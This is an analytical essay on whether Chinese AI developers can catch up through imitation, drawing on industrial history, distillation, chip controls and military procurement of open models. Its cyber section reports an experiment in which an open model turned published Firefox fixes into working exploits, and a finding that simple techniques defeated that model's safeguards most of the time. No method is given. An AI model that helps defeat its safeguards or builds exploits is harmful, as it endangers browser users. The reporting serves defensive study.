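Samsung started making modern memory chips in 1983, several years behind the American and Japanese leaders. Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) describes how Samsung licensed a design from the American company Micron and recruited engineers of Korean origin who had worked in the United States. Samsung lost a lot of money at first but came closer to the leaders with each generation of chips. By 1993 it was the largest memory-chip maker in the world.

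The Soviet Union copied chips too, with much worse results. AI Under Heaven retells a story from Chris Miller's *Chip War*, in which an official handed engineers a smuggled Texan chip and told them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". Miller argues that this policy condemned the country to permanent second place. Soviet computers also lagged. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to copy IBM's System/360, which dated from 1964. Their first machines appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced the System/360's successor.

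Samsung and the Soviet chip industry both copied, so copying can't explain why Samsung succeeded and the Soviet industry failed. Samsung could buy foreign production equipment, and it had to satisfy customers who could choose Japanese chips instead. Soviet engineers had sample chips but lacked the machines, materials and experience to make them reliably, and their customers had little choice. China's AI developers resemble Samsung in having experienced researchers and demanding customers, but their restricted access to equipment is more like the Soviet Union's.

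A third precedent suggests that imitation has become harder over time. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares Imperial Germany, which built a rival to Britain's battleship Dreadnought, with modern China, which has struggled to match American jet fighters. It concludes that copying no longer saves time or money because weapons are now so complex.

Much of their explanation concerns small faults. In War on the Rocks, they write that even 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code cause serious difficulties, because a modern fighter's software runs to millions of lines, and each million would contain 5,900 defects. A spy can steal the code or the drawings but can't learn from them how the original engineers found and fixed such problems.

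Other scholars disputed the argument, and Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues debated it in *Correspondence* (2019), in the journal that had published it. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), in The Diplomat, objected that export controls, patents and anti-proliferation treaties also slow the spread of weapons, so complexity need not explain all of China's difficulty. It added that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy what it can't build. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), also in The Diplomat, that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter, and that China lagged in engines and aerospace software as well as stealth.

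A language model can be useful with a failure rate that would make an aircraft unsafe to fly, as R1 was despite its errors on mathematics problems. Engineers can also copy a model's design more easily than a jet engine's, as Moonshot did when it adapted DeepSeek's V3. Gilli and Gilli's argument fits the machines that make advanced chips far better than the models.

It may begin to fit the models too, as they take on longer tasks. If one model makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of steps and another on 0.5 per cent, their success rates on a single step are almost identical. On a task with 100 steps, the first succeeds 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the second 61 per cent. This calculation assumes that models never correct their mistakes, though good ones often do. Still, the widening gap is consistent with UK AISI's finding that open models trailed further on a long simulated cyberattack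 than on short tasks.

### A fast target and no final stage

Industrial followers could be years late and still sell what they had copied. If a chemical stays in use for 20 years, an imitator who arrives after four years still has 16 years to sell it. By contrast, AI leaders released a new model every 51 days on average in what Cloutier and colleagues call the agent era, so a follower four months behind has missed at least two releases. Kimi K3 fell down the Artificial Analysis index within about two months, although the model itself had not become worse.

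This speed mainly hurts followers, but it also makes starting late less of a disadvantage. Much of what the leaders knew in 2019 is obsolete, and a newcomer doesn't have to learn it. xAI reached frontier scores about two years after it was founded, whereas Rostow allowed 60 years for reaching maturity. But xAI had enormous amounts of money, so its rise does not show that most newcomers could do the same.

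Rostow defined maturity by the most advanced technology of the time, so a mature economy, like an AI developer, had to keep up with a moving frontier. His idea still fits AI badly, because a country that had learned to make steel, chemicals and machine tools seldom lost the ability within a few years. Developers near the AI frontier seem to have to re-establish their position with each major release. Meta had money, chips, researchers and base models of its own, but Llama 4 still disappointed many users.

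The lack of a final stage is a disadvantage only to followers who want to be at the frontier. Others can catch up permanently on tasks that require only a fixed level of ability. An airline that wants a model to answer routine questions about baggage, for example, will eventually find one that is good enough, and further progress by the leaders won't make that model worse.

### Cheap copies and restricted machines

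A nineteenth-century manufacturer who imported a spinning machine got equipment that helped him make more cloth and more money, and his workers learned by running and repairing it. A company that downloads a finished AI model gets the product immediately and at almost no cost, which is a better deal than any industrial latecomer had, but it gets little practice in training models. Cursor built a competitive coding model on Kimi's weights within months, then turned to a partner with far more chips when it wanted to train its own base model.

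The distinction between using AI and making it is not complete, because a model can also help build other models. It can write training code, grade answers and invent practice tasks, and several Chinese firms allegedly used Claude in these ways. A spinning machine could not help design a better spinning machine. Free copies therefore help followers a great deal in using AI and somewhat less in making it.

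AI leaders' habit of selling a product while hiding the process behind it also has a precedent. Mansfield found that American firms were more reluctant to send new manufacturing processes abroad than new products, because they found illegal copying of a process harder to detect. An AI leader has the same problem, since it can check the answers a rival's model gives for signs of copying but can't see how the rival trained the model.

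In Gerschenkron's account, one of the main advantages of industrial latecomers was that they could equip their factories with newer machines than many British firms owned. Chinese AI developers are instead at a disadvantage in equipment, because they mostly have to use older or weaker chips than the leaders do.

Britain once imposed similar restrictions. It forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but both the skills and the machines got out anyway. A good workshop could copy a smuggled spinning machine, whereas Chinese manufacturers still can't make enough high-bandwidth memory for their AI chips. Britain also couldn't stop machines already running abroad, while an American company can close an account or end a chip rental in a day.

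The leaders' power to withdraw these inputs clearly hurts followers, but the evidence on how much is still thin and consists largely of anonymous accounts of delays at Zhipu and Moonshot. Followers keep the weights they have already downloaded, so a cut-off would slow their progress without returning them to where they began.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Steam engines could not design better steam engines, but AI systems may take over much of AI research. If they do, the leaders' better models will also do better research, and a given lag in months will mean a much larger gap in capability.

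Suppose effective compute multiplies by 13 every year, the rate that fits the Institute for Progress's estimate. A leader with a seven-month lead then has about 4.5 times the follower's effective compute (13^(7/12)). Now suppose progress becomes twice as fast once a developer reaches some level, so that effective compute multiplies by 169 (13²) every year. When the follower reaches that level, seven months after the leader, the leader has about 20 times the follower's effective compute. The lag is still seven months, assuming the follower can speed up just as much with fewer chips.

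AI Under Heaven raises the opposite possibility, that a Chinese laboratory could distil a model capable of improving itself and never need to copy an American one again. That seems too simple, because a student model may lack some of the teacher's abilities, and a system that improves itself would presumably still need chips to run experiments and train its successors. If compute remained the limit, the country with more of it would keep improving its models faster. On balance, self-improvement would probably hurt followers with little compute. All of this rests on theoretical models and guesses, because no laboratory has yet built a system that can carry on AI research without people.

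### China as a late industrialiser in AI research

In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 712,878 AI papers published between 2000 and 2019 to try to measure imitation in the field. They compared China with South Korea and other Asian economies. In the standard account, firms in those economies learned from foreign partners and moved step by step into more valuable exports. They argue that China relied less on foreign investment and more on rapid imitation combined with its own research.

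They measured imitation through the keywords of papers whose authors were all in China or all in the United States. The similarity of two sets of keywords is

J = (keywords in both sets) / (keywords in either set).

Min and colleagues matched each year of American papers to the year in which Chinese papers had the most similar keywords. If the American papers of 2010 best matched the Chinese papers of 2015, the lag was five years. The lag averaged 5.6 years between 2000 and 2009, had fallen to one year by 2015 and disappeared in 2018.

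The last result is weaker than it seems because the data stop in 2019, so the method could not find a lag longer than one year for American papers from 2018. For papers from 2015 the limit was four years, which makes the fall to one year more convincing. The measure is also noisy. It gave a lag of nine years for 2007 and five for 2010, and research in China can hardly have changed that much in three years.

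China had published more AI papers a year than the United States since 2014, but their quality lagged behind their quantity. For each country, Min and colleagues divided the number of its papers among the most cited fifth by the number expected if its papers were typical. China's ratio rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1, while the American ratio was almost always above 1.5. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, partly because researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country.

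Min and colleagues suggested that China might by then be on an independent path. Later events don't support this very well, at least for the best models. OpenAI described GPT-3 two years after the lag in topics had supposedly disappeared, and many Chinese laboratories later built their first language models on Meta's Llama. Working on the same subjects as the leaders did not mean that Chinese developers could match the leaders' next large advance.

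### Parts of the theory that still apply

The idea of absorptive capacity applies best to AI. The academic team that rebuilt much of AlphaFold 2 from an outline had come second to DeepMind in the same contest. DeepSeek could use the hints about o1 partly because it had just trained a strong base model. Min and colleagues mention researchers who returned to China from abroad as well as free access to papers and code, and the papers would have been much less useful without people who understood them. Cohen and Levinthal's warning about firms that stop investing suggests a risk in relying on downloaded weights, since a company that never trains a base model may lose the ability to judge how others train theirs.

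The development of AI only partly supports Gerschenkron's theory that the state matters more where private capital is scarcer. Private capital was scarcer in China, where AI start-ups raised $9.9 billion in 2020, compared with $23.6 billion in the United States, according to figures cited by Min and colleagues. Yet DeepSeek grew out of a private investment firm, High-Flyer, and South Korea has found that a government-funded programme does not guarantee a frontier model on its own.

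The closest parallel with Gerschenkron is in chips. Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, giving up computing power in the short term to protect Chinese chip makers. Gerschenkron noted that very backward economies similarly put making machinery ahead of satisfying present demand. The policy may eventually give China an independent supply of chips. But in Lin's account of post-war import substitution, many governments protected advanced industries for decades without making them competitive.

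Developers also replace inputs they can't get, much as German banks and the Russian state replaced missing private capital. They rent chips abroad, store weights in fewer bits, and use other models' answers instead of paying experts. These substitutes work, but the chips' owner can end the rental, and a model trained on another model's answers gains only some of that model's abilities.

### Does imitation prevent overtaking?

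Some Chinese AI leaders worry that copying will keep their companies in second place. AI Under Heaven, citing a paraphrase in the Chinese news outlet LatePost, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave this as a reason for his ban on distilling other companies' models. He said distillation merely reproduces what Claude can already do, so it can narrow the gap but makes it difficult to surpass the leader.

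We know Zhang's reasoning only second-hand, and the ban may have had other motives. AI Under Heaven notes that The Information attributed it to fear of the White House's reaction. The ban was also less of a change than it seemed, because ByteDance had prohibited distilling closed models since 2023, after distilling OpenAI's products.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that Chinese researchers have made AI models more efficient without developing their underlying principles. The Communist Party seems less concerned. In August 2026 its theoretical magazine, Qiushi, defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI open to the world.

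Zhang is right about distillation in a narrow sense, because a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do. That doesn't mean a company that distils can never lead. Samsung began with a licensed design. William Perkin made the first successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, and German firms started out by copying British and French dyes. By 1914 the German firms made 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes, according to Moon in *Skip the Frontier*.

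Moon draws a different lesson from the same period. Britain dominated textiles, iron and steam, and its rivals passed it by investing in chemicals and electricity, where its lead was smaller. Moon therefore advises countries outside the AI industry to stop chasing today's models and prepare for the next technology, perhaps humanoid robots. The essay is a personal argument that offers little support for choosing robots, and dyes are an awkward example of skipping the leader's technology because Perkin was British. But it describes a real way for a follower to overtake a leader without beating it where it is strongest.

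In AI, too, some imitators have become leaders. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had invented. Anthropic is rumoured to have matched o1 within about two weeks. If that is true, it was a follower in reasoning models, and a year later its Opus 4.5 opened the era of agents. Both companies borrowed an idea and then did original work. They also had far more computing power than Chinese start-ups have.

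Chinese developers have also produced original work. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that Moonshot adopted, and GRPO, which Cursor used as the starting point for its reinforcement learning. Tang would presumably class these as improvements in efficiency, which is fair but understates their importance. A developer that needs half as much compute for a given result can use the other half for a more capable model, so efficiency can also raise the highest capability it can reach. But DeepSeek published both methods, so richer competitors can use them too.

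Copying could still do indirect harm if it leaves too little time for original work. AI Under Heaven describes strong commercial pressure in China to release an equivalent of each American advance within four to six months, and a laboratory with few chips may never try a risky idea of its own. Nobody has measured how much research is lost this way. DeepSeek, at least, combined copying with original work in R1, which it released six months after Liang warned against imitation. R1 reproduced a capability OpenAI had already shown, using an algorithm DeepSeek had invented.

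## From a comparable model to comparable military and national capability

Even if a follower's best model scores the same as the leader's on every test, the follower's government may get much less out of it. Benchmarks measure how well a model answers a set of questions, but to benefit from the model, an army or an economy has to run thousands of copies and reorganise its work around them.

### The same model on unequal hardware

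If a model solves a task on 5 per cent of its attempts, a country with enough chips for 10 attempts has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A country with the same model and 16 times as many chips can make 160 attempts, which raises the chance above 99.9 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a success. Benchmarks usually allow every model the same number of attempts, so they do not measure this advantage.

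DeepSeek's plans show how hard it can be to get chips even for running models. According to a Chinese news report, *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为芯片 推动国产AI算力部署* (2026), the company wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly to serve its existing models. Huawei will probably make only a few hundred thousand of these chips this year and has other customers, so the order could take more than a year to fill. Based on specifications published by Tom's Hardware, the whole order would equal about 6,400 to 9,100 of Nvidia's Rubin chips in raw computing power, and about 29,000 to 34,000 in memory speed, which often matters more for answering requests.

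Besides getting chips, armed forces have to run the model on networks that an enemy can't reach, give it access to secret data, find out how it fails and teach officers when to overrule it.

### What an armed force has to change

*Adoption-capacity theory*, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010), holds that who adopts a military innovation depends on money and *organisational capital*. The money buys or builds the technology, and organisational capital is the capacity to change how a force recruits, trains and operates. An aircraft carrier requires a lot of both, because a navy must pay for the ship and then learn an unfamiliar way of fighting. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a rigid organisation may be unable to adopt it.

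States that can't afford an innovation, or can't reorganise themselves to use it, can instead look for a way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or move towards neutrality, according to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book in an Emirati military magazine.

Open weights help an armed force get a model far more than they help it get the hardware to run one. The weights are free to download, and the force can run them on an isolated network, which it can't do with a model that a foreign company sells only over the internet. It still has to pay for servers. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), tried to get advanced AI chips through a network of institutions and commercial firms between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026).

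Open weights don't make a general more likely to trust a model's advice. If Horowitz is right, militaries should adopt open models quickly for work that doesn't alter the chain of command, such as paperwork and translation, and slowly for planning and targeting. Where a model controls a weapon, the weapon must also work, so Gilli and Gilli's argument that complex hardware is hard to copy applies again.

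The theory's weak point is that flexibility is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a proxy for it, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, replied that size would be a better proxy. If scholars can't agree on how to measure flexibility in small groups, they will find it harder still to say in advance whether the PLA has enough. The reasoning can also become circular if we conclude that an army was flexible enough because it adopted the technology.

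### Military use on record

The first well-documented case involved Meta's Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and analysing intelligence. They claimed it beat some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using ChatBIT.

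Joelle Pineau of Meta called ChatBIT's 100,000 fine-tuning records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than pre-training. Still, ChatBIT probably learned more style than knowledge from its examples, as the imitation models of 2023 did. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had little means of enforcing this once the weights were public.

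DeepSeek's models began to appear in military records soon afterwards. Taiwan News, citing Reuters, counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025 that mentioned them. The most recent evidence comes from the House committees' investigation of November 2026, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The table combines the committees' procurement records with the two Llama papers and a vehicle described in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025).

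| Date | Kind of evidence | Model | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | research paper | Llama 2 | intelligence analysis (ChatBIT) |
| reported November 2024 | research paper from the aircraft maker AVIC | Llama 2 | training strategies for airborne jamming |
| October 2024 | procurement notice | Zhipu's GLM | military office network |
| February 2025 | public unveiling | DeepSeek | Norinco's P60 combat-support vehicle |
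| January 2026 | procurement notice | Qwen, DeepSeek | command information system |
| May 2026 | request for comments | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | writing software and building agents offline |
| 2 July 2026 | procurement notice | DeepSeek or Qwen | medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | procurement notice | DeepSeek | cyber training range |

None of these records proves that a combat unit relies on an open model. A paper shows that researchers tried something, and a procurement notice shows that an office wanted to buy it. Reuters couldn't confirm that anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs, according to DroneXL (2025). The P60 comes closest to a fielded system, because Norinco, a state-owned arms company, has built and publicly shown the vehicle. But that doesn't show that any unit uses it, and Norinco has reasons to advertise a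 famous model. The House committees didn't identify any live operation in which the military used DeepSeek.

The absence of such proof is not very reassuring, since armies seldom announce what they use. The notices show steady interest across many kinds of work. Researchers at Georgetown University who read thousands of PLA procurement requests from the past three years found experiments with unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, target acquisition and deepfake disinformation, The Decoder reports. The notices for office and medical work fit the prediction that undemanding uses come first, but the command system and the cyber range are more ambitious. The notices aren't much of a test of Horowitz's theory until someone can show which purchases led to daily use.

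Chinese military researchers have also copied by distillation, training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). These papers and patents are also records of research.

How far Chinese developers cooperate with the military is less certain. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The tenders don't establish this, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights without asking the company. The House committees report that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees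 have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company, but they don't say what the visitors discussed.

### When a lag of months matters

For most military purposes, a few months' delay in getting a model is small compared with the time an organisation takes to put it into service. Suppose a follower gets a capability seven months after the leader and needs 24 months to field it, while the leader's forces need 36. The follower fields it 31 months after the leader's laboratory reached it, five months before the leader's forces do. If both need 36 months, the follower fields it seven months after the leader, which is a short delay for a system that may serve for ten years.

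Cyberattack is different because an attacker can use a new model almost immediately, with few people and no new equipment. Success then depends on whether the model can beat the target's current defences, and a model that trails the frontier may well be able to.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment at Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu, turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on its Firefox browser. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 in compute for each. Users could have lost files or passwords just by visiting a malicious page. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the leaders in cyber skills.

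The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the experiment's cost. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preparation and early tests. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and failed to compromise it, though they don't regard that as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models or better instructions. They also make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. The result shows only that a model well behind the frontier can endanger a browser with 200 million users for a sum many criminals could afford. Having fewer chips than the United States would hardly hold a government back from this kind of attack.

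Leaders argue that their head start gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model had found, and predicts that defenders can now win "decisively".

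That makes Epoch AI's result more troubling, since the browser it compromised had already been through this process. The head start removed flaws that attackers might otherwise have found. But attackers can also learn from each published fix where a flaw was, and the fix protects users only once it is installed on their machines. Epoch AI (2026) found that major organisations published around 1,550 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

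The value of a few months' lead depends on what defenders do with it. Finding flaws early helps a browser maker that can update its users within days much more than it helps protect a hospital device or a power station that nobody has updated for years. For such targets, a lag of six months only postpones the danger. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but that may be too slow when the model needed less than two days.

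Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic is judging a competitor here, but the finding points to a real difference between a lag in skill and a lag in what attackers can access. A leader's model may be more capable yet less useful to an attacker, because its owner can refuse requests and close accounts. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can download the open model too.

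### Spread through the economy

National power rests on more than armed forces. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that rises is the one that spreads the most important technologies most widely through its economy. He disputes the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industry and collecting its profits. In his account, the technologies that matter most, such as electricity and computers, have uses almost everywhere, and the gains come over decades as one industry after another reorganises around them. Spreading them requires large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

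German firms dominated synthetic dyes before 1914, for instance, but Ding thinks the United States gained more from the period because it spread machine tools and mechanical engineering through many industries. In earlier work he found that China did much better on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely its economy uses new technology, a gap he called China's "diffusion deficit".

For a state with a copied or open model, a seven-month lag hardly matters if the economy takes 20 years to absorb the technology. But copying a model doesn't supply the engineers who would adapt it for factories and hospitals. A state with many such engineers could gain more from a second-best model than the model's inventor does.

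Ding's theory is based on a few industrial revolutions, and AI may not follow the same pattern. Software spreads faster than electric motors, which required new factories. Being first would also matter much more than Ding expects if AI automated AI research.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, criticises the broader habit of treating every Chinese strength as a sign that China is winning. Qian groups the usual claims into inputs (talent, electricity and data) and uses (commercial success, open-weight models and diffusion). She thinks many of them have little bearing on frontier capability. She also argues that people who make these claims often mistake ambitions for achievements, which is easy to do with military tenders too.

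She answers stories about famous researchers returning to China with a broader count. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. China also has no obvious advantage in data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and platforms such as WeChat keep their material from outside developers.

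Her case on inputs is convincing, although one of her figures looks extreme. She says Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for junior researchers imply between two sevenths and four sevenths. Very large pay packages for senior staff could explain part of the difference.

The opposing case is that a country can fall behind at the frontier and still supply most of the world's AI, if most customers don't need the best model. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of American requests on the marketplace OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models in August 2026, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole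 market, because it attracts developers who want to switch between models. It also misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs downloaded weights privately, so the true share could be lower or higher.

Qian's main concern is whether the United States can safely slow down at the frontier. Market share matters less for that question than for long-run national power as Ding understands it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, compares Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it later cost billions of dollars, but a model is much easier to replace than a telephone network.

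China also earns less from the dependence than the comparison with Huawei suggests. Huawei sold its equipment, whereas Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. By Ding's standard, Airbnb's use of a Chinese model on servers in the United States to answer customers is helping AI spread through the American economy.
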